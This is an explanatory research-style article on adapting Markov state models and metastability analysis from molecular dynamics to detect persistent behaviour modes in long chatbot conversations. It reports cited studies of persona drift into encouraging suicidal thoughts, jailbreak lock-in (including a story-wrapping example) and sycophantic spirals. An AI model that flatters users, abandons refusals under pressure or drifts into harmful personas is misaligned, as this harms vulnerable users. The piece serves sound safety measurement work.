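# Detecting persistent behavioral modes in long language model conversations with metastable state analysis

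## What is a metastable state, and what would one look like in a conversation?

Metastable state analysis is a family of statistical methods for finding the long-lived states of a constantly moving system and estimating how long the system stays in each one. Chemists and mathematicians developed it for molecular dynamics, the computer simulation of how atoms in a molecule move. Its main tool is the Markov state model, a table of probabilities for going from one state to another, which researchers estimate from the simulated motion.

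Chatbot researchers have begun to describe something that sounds similar. In a long conversation, a language model (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes text in reply to text) may slip out of its usual character, stop refusing harmful requests, or start agreeing with whatever the user writes, and then stay that way for many turns. Researchers don't yet know whether the chemists' methods can detect such behavior and measure how long it lasts.

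### Molecules that flip

The atoms of a protein in water constantly vibrate on a scale of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), while the protein's overall fold stays the same. *Probing molecular kinetics with Markov models* (Prinz, Keller and Noé, 2011) describes how a protein fluctuates within one set of structures for a long time, until it has gathered enough thermal energy to move to another set, where it fluctuates again. *Transfer Operator Approach to Conformational Dynamics in Biomolecular Systems* (Schütte, Huisinga and Deuflhard, 1999) puts these moves on a scale of nanoseconds to milliseconds, or roughly a million to a trillion vibrations.

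A metastable state, or mode, is a group of configurations that the system explores quickly and leaves rarely. Both conditions are necessary. Suppose a molecule moves slowly through a long series of shapes, each slightly different from the last. It takes a long time to leave any stretch of the series, but it doesn't mix within that stretch, so its later shape depends heavily on its current one. In a mode, the molecule moves through the whole group many times before leaving, and by then the shape it entered in no longer affects what it does next.

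Mathematicians have defined metastability precisely in several ways. Beltrán and Landim (2010), in *Metastability of Reversible Finite State Markov Processes*, prove that, in the limit where jumps between modes become very rare, the process almost surely visits any given state of a mode before it leaves that mode. The time it stays in the mode is exponentially distributed, so its chance of leaving in the next moment doesn't depend on how long it has been there. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Aggregation-diffusion with Metastability*, use another definition, taken from the probability literature. It divides the longest average time to fall into some mode from outside by the shortest average time to get from one mode to another. The closer this ratio is to zero, the more metastable the system.

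Researchers use "metastable" in two senses. The stricter sense comes from conditions that the physicists Penrose and Lebowitz set out in 1971, which Cui and colleagues also recount. One condition is that a system that has left a metastable state is unlikely to return. For example, mixed hydrogen and oxygen can remain unreacted for years, but a spark turns them into water, and they don't turn back. People who simulate proteins use the word more loosely, for any of several shapes that the molecule moves back and forth between. The looser sense is more useful for conversations, because a chatbot that starts complying with harmful requests might well go back to refusing them, and it is worth knowing how often that happens.

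### A chain with two states

A trajectory is the sequence of states that one molecule, or one conversation, passes through. It has the Markov property if the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state, not on how the system reached it. In a simple board game, for example, where the counter lands next depends only on its current square and the dice.

The transition matrix is a table that contains all the rules of such a system. Each row lists the probabilities of every possible next state, given one present state. The smallest interesting case has two states, A and B. On each turn, a system in A moves to B with probability a, and a system in B moves to A with probability b.

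| | Next turn in A | Next turn in B |
|---|---|---|
| Now in A | 1 − a | a |
| Now in B | b | 1 − b |

Suppose the system is in A with probability p. One turn later that probability is p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b, which rearranges to

b + (1 − a − b)p.

This rule leaves p unchanged only when p = b/(a + b). That split between A and B is the chain's stationary distribution, the mix it settles into in the long run from any starting point.

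Each turn multiplies the distance between p and that final value by 1 − a − b, which is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix. A matrix usually changes the proportions between the numbers in a list it acts on. For certain lists, though, it only multiplies every number by the same constant, and that constant is an eigenvalue. A two-state chain has two eigenvalues. The first is always 1 and belongs to the stationary distribution, which doesn't change. The second is 1 − a − b, and it determines how fast the influence of the starting point fades.

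The implied timescale is the number of turns after which the distance has shrunk to 1/e of what it was, or about 37%:

t = −1/ln(1 − a − b).

The formula makes sense when the second eigenvalue lies between 0 and 1. The dwell time in A is a separate quantity. It averages 1/a turns, because a stay lasts one turn with probability a, two turns with probability (1 − a)a, and so on.

With invented exit probabilities of a = b = 0.05, the second eigenvalue is 0.90, the implied timescale is 9.5 turns and the mean dwell time in A is 20 turns. The two times differ because dwell time counts only the turns before the first exit, while the implied timescale measures how long knowing the starting state helps predict the current one. Exits from A and returns from B both make the starting state less informative. If 100 systems start in A, then after 20 turns, on average, 36 will never have left and another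 20 will have left and returned. That puts 56 in A, close to the 50 expected without knowing where they started.

When a and b are small, the implied timescale is roughly 1/(a + b), so it is always shorter than either dwell time and depends mostly on the faster of the two exits. Darve and Ryu (2018), in *Computing reaction rates in bio-molecular systems using discrete macro-states*, distinguish the same quantities for chemical reactions. The second eigenvalue gives a rate of relaxation, and the forward and backward rates are separate quantities that have to be calculated from the model.

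If a + b = 1, both rows of the matrix are identical and the second eigenvalue is 0, so the present state gives no information about the next one. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) uses this case as its baseline for dialogue. The paper labels each turn of a conversation by whether the model shows some behavior, such as refusal, and adds up the two diagonal entries of the matrix. The total is 1 plus the second eigenvalue, so a total above 1 means the behavior carries over from one turn to the next.

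A chain with only two states can show slow exit from a mode but not fast mixing within one, because each mode is a single state. To show both, we can split A and B into two microstates each. Microstates are the small cells into which an analyst divides the possible states before counting. A now consists of curt refusals and refusals with an explanation, and B of partial and full compliance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model swaps between the two microstates of a mode with probability 0.4 per turn and crosses to the other mode with probability 0.05, landing on either of its microstates equally often. The second eigenvalue is still 0.90, with its timescale of 9.5 turns. The next is 0.15, which gives a timescale of about half a turn. The refusing therefore persists, while the style of a refusal almost immediately stops depending on the style of earlier ones. This gap between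 slow and fast timescales is the signature of a mode. Finding the groups is much harder with hundreds of microstates and no labels showing which belong together.

### Why borrow this for chatbots

The approach began with a problem in simulating molecules. In 1999 Schütte and colleagues noted that drug designers cared about events that take seconds, while simulations reached nanoseconds at most. The simulations were too short for a molecule to change shape often enough to measure the changes directly. An earlier paper by Deuflhard, Dellnitz and colleagues, which Darve and Ryu date to 1996, had suggested treating a molecule's long-lived shapes as "almost invariant" sets, which are regions that the motion rarely leaves, and computing them from the eigenvectors of a transfer operator. A transfer operator is the rule that carries a distribution of possible starting points forward in time, and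 a transition matrix is its finite version.

In *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, a collection of expert views on the field, Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026) credit Schütte's group with first linking this theory to the shapes of small molecules, and William Swope's group with first systematically building Markov state models from simulation data. Swope, Pitera and Suits (2004) present the theory for the latter work in *Describing Protein Folding Kinetics by Molecular Dynamics Simulations. 1. Theory*. The two lines of work seem to have started independently. Researchers have since applied the models in other fields, including climate science, though the roundtable's contributors still disagree about how best to build one.

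Chatbot researchers face a milder version of the same mismatch. Their test conversations often run to 15 or 20 turns, so if a model can get stuck in some mode for 100 turns, hardly any of those tests will show a whole stay. But the model has a chance to leave the mode at each turn, so researchers can pool a few thousand such turns from many short conversations and get a usable estimate of the exit probability. Prinz and colleagues point out that the pieces of trajectory can be orders of magnitude shorter than the slowest process being timed.

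This only works if the Markov property holds well enough and the rules stay the same from turn to turn. Physics guarantees both for a molecule, at least when one tracks every atom, but nothing guarantees them for a conversation. A language model bases each reply on its context, the text of the conversation so far, so a label like "refusing" leaves out nearly everything that shapes the next turn.

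### Three behaviors that might persist

With one turn as the time step, meaning one user message and the reply to it, three behaviors look like candidates for modes.

Persona drift is a model's movement away from its trained or assigned character during a conversation. In one example from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B talked with another language model that was playing a distressed user. Over many turns, Llama left its usual assistant character and ended up encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts. Across many simulated conversations, they saw strong drift in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, and very little in coding and writing help.

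They also found that the model's position at a given turn depended mostly on the latest user message, and much less on its previous positions. So some of what persists may be the subject and the user's mood, which would make the mode, if there is one, a property of the whole exchange. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines the phenomenon as a "progressive divergence" from the assigned role, but researchers looking for metastable modes can't assume that the change is gradual.

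A jailbreak is any trick that gets a model past its training to refuse. In jailbreak lock-in, a model keeps complying with harmful requests after it has once stopped refusing. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous four times, and the model declines each time. On the fifth try, the user puts the request in a short story and gets a partial answer. On the sixth, the user asks without the story, and the model still answers.

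Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a second copy of each tested model play a user who kept pressing for a harmful answer. An automatic classifier rated 85 to 100% of first replies safe, but only 15 to 44% at message 101. The safe share kept falling even as the classifier rated the user's messages increasingly mild. Salmani and Lewis suspect that earlier concessions in the context make further ones more likely. They add that a mild-looking message can still pursue a harmful goal.

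A falling average can occur without lock-in, however. In one of their settings, 28% of the replies at message 101 were safe. If we treat this as the stationary share for illustration, a chain that leaves the safe state with probability 0.72 and the unsafe state with probability 0.28 would produce it, even though each reply is independent of the last. Runs of unsafe replies would then last 3.6 turns on average. Exit probabilities of 0.036 and 0.014 would produce the same 28%, but with unsafe runs averaging about 71 turns. Only the second chain shows lock-in, and distinguishing the two requires the order of replies within each conversation. If each concession also makes the next more likely, the model becomes less likely to return to refusing the longer it has complied, and a constant exit probability can't describe that.

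A sycophantic spiral is agreement with a user that grows or persists because earlier agreement is in the context. Sycophancy alone is the tendency of chatbots to agree too much and to flatter, which several studies have documented, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). In one real conversation from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a user mused that an AI's inability to feel stillness might be a barrier to sentience, and the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy." In these logs, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. That percentage is high, but it doesn't show that one such message leads to the next.

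*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates this loop with a perfectly rational user who starts out undecided about a question and discusses it with a bot. The user almost never became 99% sure of the false answer when the bot was impartial. This happened more often with a sycophantic bot than with either an impartial one or one that made things up regardless of the user's views. The user's belief builds up over the simulated conversation, so an analyst who labels only the chatbot's replies could miss the slow part of the process.

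### Drift, attractors, modes and dead ends

People who write about chatbots use "drift", "attractor" and "stuck" almost interchangeably, but each word describes a different kind of motion and implies something different about what happens next.

In gradual drift, the model's behavior changes a little every turn without crossing a boundary between modes, so it makes no sense to ask how long it stayed in one. Averaging over conversations can make abrupt jumps look like drift. If each of 100 conversations jumps from one mode to another, but at a different turn, their average changes smoothly.

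An attractor is a region that nearby trajectories move toward and, if undisturbed, never leave. In Schütte and colleagues' terms, it is an invariant set rather than an almost invariant one. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns and found that each model ended up in its own region of style and content, largely regardless of topic. They also describe the best-known case, the "spiritual bliss" state, in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 move from discussing philosophy to thanking each other to exchanging symbols with almost no words. This happened in over 90% of such conversations.

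Ko and Geiping are right to call their regions only "attractor-like". A model with a 0.02 chance per turn of leaving a mode would still be in it after 20 turns about two thirds of the time, so 20 turns are too few to tell whether it never leaves or rarely does. Also, when they paired different models, each tended to pull the other away from its usual region, some much more strongly than others. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which also uses the vocabulary of attractors, cautions that a model fed its own text is not strictly a smooth dynamical system, because the experimenter decides how the text is fed back in.

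The rules of the chain give an absorbing state an exit probability of exactly zero. The clearest example in a chat is its end, because there is no next turn once the user has closed the window. Lock-in would be absorbing only if no later message could bring the refusals back, which is a much stronger claim than saying they rarely return.

A metastable mode has a small but nonzero exit probability, and the implied timescale alone does not distinguish it from an absorbing state. Suppose a model leaves refusal with probability 0.05 per turn and returns to it with probability 0.001. The implied timescale is 19.1 turns, and a model that has begun to comply goes back to refusing after 1,000 turns on average. If the return probability were zero, the model would never go back, but the implied timescale would be almost the same, at 19.5 turns. Distinguishing the two cases requires conversations in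 which the model has already begun to comply, with enough turns after that point to observe a return to refusal.

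## How does molecular dynamics find long-lived states in trajectories?

A molecular simulation records the position of every atom at perhaps a million moments, but it doesn't label which snapshots belong to the same mode or how many modes there are. Researchers usually find the modes by compressing the snapshots in stages. As *VAMPnets for deep learning of molecular kinetics* (Mardt, Pasquali and colleagues, 2017) describes, they choose features, reduce them to between 2 and 100 slow coordinates, divide the space of those coordinates into 100 to 1,000 microstates, estimate a transition matrix, and merge the microstates into a few modes. A poor decision at any stage can cause large errors in the final model.

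### From atoms to microstates

Features are the numbers that describe a snapshot. Raw atomic positions are awkward features because they change when the molecule drifts or rotates, even if its shape stays the same. Researchers often instead use distances between parts of the molecule, the angles at which its chain twists, or a list of which parts touch. Gerhard Stock, a contributor to the roundtable by Zuckerman and colleagues, calls the choice of features arguably the most important step. His example is a 60-microsecond simulation of the protein T4 lysozyme, described by about 400 contact distances. About 90% of these varied independently, so Stock regards them as noise. One cluster of about 30 contacts captured the opening and closing of the protein's "mouth".

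Time-lagged independent component analysis (tICA) then finds the combinations of features that change most slowly. An older method, principal component analysis, finds the combinations that vary most, which may not be the slowest. Suppose a protein has a floppy tail that swings widely but comes back within a nanosecond, and a hinge that shifts slightly every few microseconds. Principal component analysis picks out the tail, while tICA picks out the hinge. In *Identification of slow molecular order parameters for Markov model construction*, Perez-Hernandez, Paul and colleagues (2013) found that the largest motions of KID, a protein fragment with no fixed shape, are not its slowest.

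For tICA, the analyst first subtracts each feature's average and then computes two tables. C(0) records how each pair of features varies together at the same moment, and C(τ) how each feature varies with every other one lag time τ later. The method then solves

C(τ) b = λ C(0) b

for lists of weights b. Each list defines a weighted sum of the features, and λ is that sum's autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between its value now and its value one lag time later. If λ is close to 1, the sum has barely changed in that time. The analyst keeps the few sums with the largest λ and drops the rest.

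The next stage is clustering, often with k-means, which places a chosen number of centers among the snapshots and assigns each snapshot to the nearest one. Perez-Hernandez and colleagues stress that the clusters only need to be small enough to trace the slow changes in fine steps, and don't have to be meaningful in themselves.

### Four microstates and two modes

Each trajectory is now a sequence of microstates. Across all trajectories, the analyst counts how often microstate i is followed by microstate j one lag time later, using only pairs within the same trajectory, and divides each row of counts by its total. In *Data-driven Reduction of Transfer Operators for Particle Clustering Dynamics*, Wehlitz, Pavliotis and colleagues (2026) apply this procedure to simulated particles that clump together. They explain that the lag time τ should be long enough that the system often moves between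 microstates, but short enough to leave plenty of observations of each move.

Suppose a chatbot's replies fall into four microstates: curt refusals, explained refusals, curt answers and explained answers. With a lag time of one turn, 200 of the counted pairs begin with a curt refusal. The next reply is another curt refusal in 120 of them, an explained refusal in 70 and a curt answer in 10. Dividing by 200 gives 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. If the other microstates follow the same pattern, the chatbot has the following transition matrix.

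| Now | Curt refusal | Explained refusal | Curt answer | Explained answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Explained refusal | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Curt answer | 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Explained answer | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

An eigenvector of this matrix gives each microstate a number so that the expected number one turn later is the current number times a constant, the eigenvalue. We can try +1 for both kinds of refusal and −1 for both kinds of answer. After a curt refusal, the expected number is 0.60 + 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.90. For the other microstates, the expected number is also 0.90 times the current one, so this is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.90. The matrix has four eigenvectors, whose entries are in the same order as the microstates in the table above.

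| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Implied timescale |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1, +1) | 1 | never fades |
| (+1, +1, −1, −1) | 0.90 | 9.5 turns |
| (+1, −1, +1, −1) | 0.30 | 0.83 turns |
| (+1, −1, −1, +1) | 0.20 | 0.62 turns |

The drop in timescale from 9.5 turns to 0.83 is a spectral gap. Two eigenvalues, including the eigenvalue of 1, lie above the gap, which suggests two modes. The second eigenvector is positive for refusals and negative for answers, so its signs sort the microstates into two groups. The third eigenvector separates curt replies from explained ones. A computer would find the same two groups with the rows shuffled and the labels removed.

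Real data don't always have such a gap. Darve and Ryu note that without one, it is hard to decide which eigenvalues to count as slow. The eigenvectors also become numerically unreliable when many eigenvalues are very close to 1.

The analysis can combine trajectories that each visit only some of the modes. Schwantes, McGibbon and Pande (2014) describe in *Perspective* a study of the β2 adrenergic receptor, a protein in cell membranes, that used tens of thousands of simulations averaging about 10 nanoseconds each. None covered the whole path from the receptor's inactive shape to its active one. But the simulations overlapped, so a transition matrix could join them, which showed that the receptor becomes active along several paths.

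### The operator behind the matrix

The transition matrix is only a finite version of the transfer operator, because a real molecule's shape varies continuously. If a huge number of copies of the molecule are spread over its possible shapes with density p(x), then one lag time later the density at shape y is

p′(y) = ∫ p(x) P(x → y) dx,

where P(x → y) is the probability density for going from x to y in time τ. This rule is linear, however complicated the forces between the atoms are: if we mix two starting densities half and half, we get the half-and-half mix of their results. It therefore has eigenfunctions, which correspond to the eigenvectors of a matrix. Any starting density is the stationary one plus a sum of eigenfunctions, each of which fades exponentially with its own timescale. After a while only the slow ones are left.

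Strictly speaking, the rule above is the propagator. Schwantes and colleagues define the transfer operator as acting on the density divided by the stationary density. *A variational approach to modeling slow processes in stochastic dynamical systems* (Noé and Nüske, 2012) shows that the two operators have the same eigenvalues, so they give the same timescales.

With two modes, the transfer operator's second eigenfunction is nearly flat within each mode and changes steeply between them. A Markov state model approximates this curve with a step function that is constant within each microstate. The approximation is worst where the curve is steep, so small microstates would help most there. But Schwantes and colleagues point out that simulations spend the least time in that region, so tiny microstates there would have very few counts. Using too few microstates makes the model underestimate the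 timescales, but adding too many leads to large statistical errors.

### Why the longest timescale wins

Noé and Nüske turned this underestimation into a way of comparing models. Take any function of the molecule's shape as a guess at the second eigenfunction, shifted to have mean 0 and scaled to have variance 1. They prove that its autocorrelation can't exceed the true second eigenvalue. The guess must be a mixture of the true eigenfunctions other than the constant one, with coefficients a₂, a₃ and so on, whose squares add up to 1. Its autocorrelation is then

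a₂²λ₂ + a₃²λ₃ + …,

which is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. An average can't be larger than its largest member, λ₂. It reaches λ₂ only if the guess is a true eigenfunction for that eigenvalue, so every error makes the timescale look shorter.

The effect can be large. Here are three ways to sort the invented chatbot's four microstates into two groups, with the timescale each one gives.

| Groups | Second eigenvalue | Implied timescale |
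|---|---|---|
| Refusals and answers | 0.90 | 9.5 turns |
| Explained answers and everything else | 0.47 | 1.3 turns |
| Curt replies and explained replies | 0.30 | 0.83 turns |

The guess in the middle row puts only one microstate in the wrong group, but the timescale falls by a factor of seven. This guess happens to be an equal mixture of the three fading eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.20 average 0.47.

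The variational approach to conformational dynamics (VAC) scores a model by the sum of its leading eigenvalues, and higher scores are better. Schwantes and colleagues point out that tICA and Markov state models are both special cases of VAC. A Markov state model approximates the slow eigenfunctions of the dynamics with functions that are constant within each state, while tICA uses weighted sums of features.

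The proof needs detailed balance, the condition that at equilibrium each transition occurs as often as its reverse. Under that condition the eigenvalues are real and the eigenfunctions are uncorrelated, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Molecules in thermal equilibrium satisfy detailed balance, though experts disagree about whether to impose it when data are limited. Conversations probably don't satisfy it, since greetings lead to requests far more often than requests lead to greetings.

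*Variational approach for learning Markov processes from time series data* (Wu and Noé, 2017) extended the idea to systems without detailed balance and to data whose distribution changes over time. Its variational approach for Markov processes (VAMP) searches for the two most highly correlated functions, one of the present state and one of the state a lag time later. It then searches for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. These correlations are called singular values, and the VAMP-2 score is the sum of their squares. The three groupings in the table score 1.81, 1.22 and 1.09, each including 1 for the constant function.

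Wu and Noé explain that choosing the model with the smallest prediction error fails because a model that maps every state to the same constant predicts its own output perfectly but contains no information.

The true dynamics set an upper limit on the VAMP score, so a higher score still means a better approximation. But the timescales come from the eigenvalues of the fitted matrix, and without detailed balance they have no guaranteed upper limit, so for conversations a longer timescale isn't by itself evidence of a better model.

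Both limits also assume that the correlations are known exactly. With limited data, a flexible model can score above the true maximum by fitting chance patterns, so researchers score it on data held back from the fitting. *Hierarchical geometric deep learning enables scalable analysis of molecular dynamics* (Pengmei, Guo et al., 2025) holds back whole trajectories where possible, because successive snapshots are so alike that a network could score well on randomly chosen ones by memorizing their neighbors. Successive turns of a chat share most of their context, so holding back whole conversations seems wise too.

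### What VAMPnets learn

A VAMPnet is a neural network that replaces every stage from choosing features to merging microstates. Mardt and colleagues feed one snapshot into the network and the snapshot from one lag time later into an identical copy. For each snapshot, the network outputs the probability that it belongs to each of a few states. Training adjusts the network to raise the VAMP-2 score, so it learns to map raw coordinates to slowly changing states without anyone specifying what those states are.

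"VAMPnets for deep learning of molecular kinetics" tests a neural network on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule whose modes chemists already know. Two twisting angles distinguish these modes, but the network received only the coordinates of ten atoms. It found six states that matched the known ones. When all the information had to pass through a layer of two units, their values correlated with the two angles at 0.95 and 0.92. On a simulation of the protein NTL9 folding and unfolding, a five-state VAMPnet gave timescales comparable to those of a conventional 40-state model.

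Training was less reliable than these results suggest. Even at the best lag times, fewer than 40% of the runs on alanine dipeptide found all three of its slowest processes, mostly because they missed the third, which was rare in the data. Mardt and colleagues left the failed runs out of their main results for that molecule. In a chatbot study, nobody would know the right number of slow processes beforehand, so failed runs would be harder to identify.

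### Partial membership

A model with hundreds of microstates still needs a way to merge them. Grouping them by the signs of their eigenvector entries worked in the four-microstate example because every entry was +1 or −1. Often, though, some entries are close to zero, and a little noise can flip their signs. *Coarse-graining with PCCA+*, part of the documentation for the Python library deeptime, gives this as the reason for robust Perron cluster cluster analysis (PCCA+), which assigns each microstate a degree of membership in each mode.

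Suppose we add a fifth microstate, evasive replies, to the invented chatbot. After an evasive reply, each kind of refusal follows with probability 0.30, each kind of answer with probability 0.10, and another evasive reply with probability 0.20. Each kind of refusal leads to an evasive reply with probability 0.03 and each kind of answer with probability 0.01, and we reduce their probabilities of staying put to make room. The second eigenvector is now 1 for refusals, 0.57 for evasive replies and −1.03 for answers. By sign alone, evasive replies would count fully as refusals. With two modes, PCCA+ rescales the eigenvector so that its largest entry becomes 1 and its smallest becomes 0:

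(0.57 + 1.03) / (1 + 1.03) = 0.79.

Evasive replies therefore have a membership of 0.79 in the refusing mode and 0.21 in the answering mode.

With three modes there are two informative eigenvectors, which give each microstate two coordinates on a plane. The points roughly fill a triangle. *Assessing transition rates as functions of environmental variables* (2022) explains that the corners represent the modes and points along the edges represent transition regions. PCCA+ finds a linear map from this triangle to a standard one, where each point's coordinates are its three memberships and add up to 1. The method is the same for more modes but uses more dimensions.

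deeptime's example uses 5,000 points that jump between two clouds with a probability of 3% per step. From 50 microstates, PCCA+ recovered the two clouds, with estimated jump probabilities of 3.8% and 2.8%. Rounding the memberships to 0 or 1 is fine for a picture, but the documentation warns against computing any rates from the rounded values. Standard PCCA+ also assumes detailed balance. *Computing the minimal rebinding effect for non-reversible processes* (2020) uses a generalized version that works without it, by replacing the eigenvectors with related lists of numbers called Schur vectors. An analyst of conversations would probably need that version.

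### Core sets

All the methods so far assign every snapshot to a state, including snapshots from the middle of a transition. A trajectory that hovers near a boundary may cross it several times without changing mode. Suppose R is a clear refusal, C is clear compliance and E is an evasive reply, and a conversation runs R, R, E, R, E, E, C, C. An analyst who counts evasive replies as compliance will find three switches between the modes.

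Core sets avoid this. The analyst marks only the central region of each mode as a core, and the space between cores belongs to no mode. Each moment then gets the label of the last core the trajectory visited. With clear refusals (R) and clear compliance (C) as the cores, the labels are R, R, R, R, R, R, C, C, with only one switch.

The analyst still has to choose the cores. One way is to look for regions where snapshots are dense. *The mechanism of RNA base fraying* (2018) defines the core of each cluster of snapshots as all points where the density is more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the cluster's maximum. In *Optimized Markov State Models for Metastable Systems*, Guarnera and Vanden-Eijnden (2016) select cores by how the system moves. They start with many small candidate regions and look for a subset of cores that trajectories reach easily from the other candidates but rarely move between.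 They score each subset by a ratio, and a smaller ratio is better. The numerator is the highest probability that a trajectory leaving one core reaches a particular other core before it returns. For each candidate left out, they find the core that a trajectory leaving the candidate is most likely to reach before it returns, and the denominator is the lowest of these probabilities.

The core-set method needs no lag time and doesn't require movement between candidate core sets to have the Markov property. PCCA+ uses a matrix that assumes this property, which can distort the modes it finds when the assumption is wrong. Core sets also seem well suited to chat transcripts, where a label like "evasive" often covers whatever didn't fit the clearer categories. But a short conversation that never reaches a core contributes no data, and in other conversations the first few turns may have no label.

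### What the experts still argue about

Participants in Zuckerman and colleagues' roundtable disagree about how many states to use. Gregory Bowman's laboratory builds models with thousands to tens of thousands of tiny states to predict experimental results, and coarse models with tens of states for interpretation. Bowman uses tiny states for prediction because experiments measure details of a protein's structure, and a large state mixes structures that would give different measurements. But every extra state requires more data, and nobody can make sense of a diagram with 50,000 states.

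Schwantes and colleagues warned against building a coarse model by merging the states of a fine one. PCCA+ preserves the slow eigenvectors of the fine model, so if that model has few transition counts per state, the errors in its eigenvectors carry over into the coarse model. They prefer to discard the fast motions first, for example with tICA, and then build a small model directly. Their approach seems better suited to conversations, because a few thousand turns are too little data to estimate a model with thousands of microstates.

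Researchers also disagree about whether the scores should favor the slowest motions. Vincent Voelz, whose group analyzes huge numbers of parallel protein simulations, warns that these are often not the interesting ones. If the protein unfolds in only one of many simulations, both VAMP and tICA can identify that outlier as an important slow process. Voelz addresses this by carefully curating the data by hand.

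This could also happen with chats. Suppose that in one of 1,000 conversations of 20 turns, the model starts writing gibberish at turn 11 and never stops. With a lag time of one turn, 9 pairs of turns begin in gibberish, and all 9 end in it. The correlation between gibberish now and gibberish one turn later is about 0.95. VAMP would therefore rank gibberish above a switch between refusing and complying that had a correlation of 0.90, even if that switch occurred in hundreds of conversations. A two-state transition matrix estimated from the same counts would give gibberish an implied timescale of about 19,000 turns, although it appeared in only ten turns of one chat.

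Someone studying chatbot safety might want to keep that conversation, since a rare failure may be exactly what they are looking for. It is good evidence that the failure can happen, but provides very little evidence of how long it lasts. In the same roundtable, Michael O'Connor and Xuhui Huang suggest a rough check for a related problem, which is to compare their neural network's slowest timescale with that of an ordinary tICA-based model. When the network's is ten or more times longer, they often find that it has overfitted and that some of its states are disconnected from the rest.

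Even if the slowest process is real, it may not be the one a researcher cares about. In a simulated landscape with nine energy wells, Edina Rosta and Ahmed Fadhluddin adjusted the energies to speed up the slowest relaxation as much as they could. That relaxation became 1,308 times faster, but the transition they had chosen to watch became slightly slower.

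## What should count as the state of a conversation?

Like a molecule, a conversation has an exact state, which is the whole text so far. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes the probabilities for the next token from its context alone. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) show in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that any such model is therefore a Markov chain whose states are all the contexts it could have. A model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context of up to K tokens has T + T² + … + Tᴷ states. Their toy model, with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context of up to three, has 14. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, they put the number of possible transitions at about 10⁹⁶³².

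Even with far fewer states, this chain's transition probabilities couldn't be estimated by counting. Each new token makes the context longer, so a transcript never returns to an earlier state, and almost every transition would appear once or not at all. The chain can revisit states only after the context is full and the model drops the oldest token each time it adds a new one. Zekri and colleagues prove that from then on, the chain approaches a single stationary distribution. Its speed depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Their toy model took about 300 steps to converge at a temperature of 1, and hadn't converged after a million steps at 0.2. A study of timescales should therefore keep the temperature fixed.

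*Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) proposes counting only the contexts that make sense. If each token has about b plausible successors, a context of K tokens from a vocabulary of T has roughly T × bᴷ⁻¹ possible states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and only five plausible successors each, a passage of 100 tokens still has about 10⁷⁴ possible versions. The user also writes part of the text, for reasons that may not appear in it.

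### Leaving things out creates memory

An analyst has to replace the text with something that recurs, such as a label. This is a projection, which gives many different contexts the same state. Projection introduces memory, meaning that the next state depends on earlier states as well as the present one, because the earlier states carry information about what the projection left out. In the roundtable by Zuckerman and colleagues, O'Connor and Huang write that projecting a molecule's motion onto a few states inevitably has this effect. The Markov property then holds only approximately, and only at lag times longer than the memory lasts.

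Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot refusing requests starts complying with probability 0.1 per turn. After its first compliant reply, it goes back to refusing with probability 0.5. After two or more compliant replies in a row, that probability falls to 0.05. A chain with three states (refusing, newly complying and settled into complying) describes this exactly. Its second eigenvalue is 0.90, which implies a timescale of 9.5 turns.

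Now suppose the analyst labels each reply only as "refuses" or "complies", and every label is correct. In the long run, a refusal follows 9.1% of compliant replies, so the two-state chain has a second eigenvalue of 0.81 and a timescale of 4.7 turns, half the true figure.

In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026), a two-state chain seems to be enough. The paper labels each turn of a conversation as agreement or disagreement and predicts how the average rate of agreement changes from turn to turn. A chain that used only the present label did about as well as one that also used the previous label, while a constant rate had nearly twice the error. But averaging over conversations hides how long each one stays in agreement, which is where memory of earlier labels would matter most.

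### Five ways to record a reply

In the short story example, the model kept answering a dangerous request after the user had dropped the story. An analyst might record the following for its last reply.

| State | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Label from a judge model | "complies" | Subject, tone, how readily the model answered |
| Sentence embedding | A few hundred numbers for the reply's meaning | How the conversation reached this point |
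| Hidden activations | Thousands of numbers from inside the model | Activations from other layers and earlier tokens |
| Position along a behavioral direction | One number, for example for harmfulness | Movement in every other direction |
| Answer to a probe question | 97% "yes" to "Would you answer this again?" | Anything nobody thought to ask |

Labels need the least data and are the easiest to interpret, but the judge model makes mistakes, which can distort the timescales.

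An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *A Computational Approach to Modeling Conversational Systems* (2025) clusters the embeddings of utterances and uses the clusters as the states of a transition matrix. A language model then names each cluster based on the utterances nearest its center. With this method, researchers don't have to decide beforehand which behaviors matter. But a refusal after one request may have the same embedding as a refusal after ten, even if the later refusal is much more likely to be followed by compliance. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) tracks embeddings over repeated rewriting but does not claim that they are the true state of the process.

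Hidden activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads the context. They should contain more of what determines the next reply, but to use them a researcher needs access to the model's internals and has to compress thousands of numbers into a few. One way to compress them is to measure their position along a single direction, as the Assistant Axis study does for persona.

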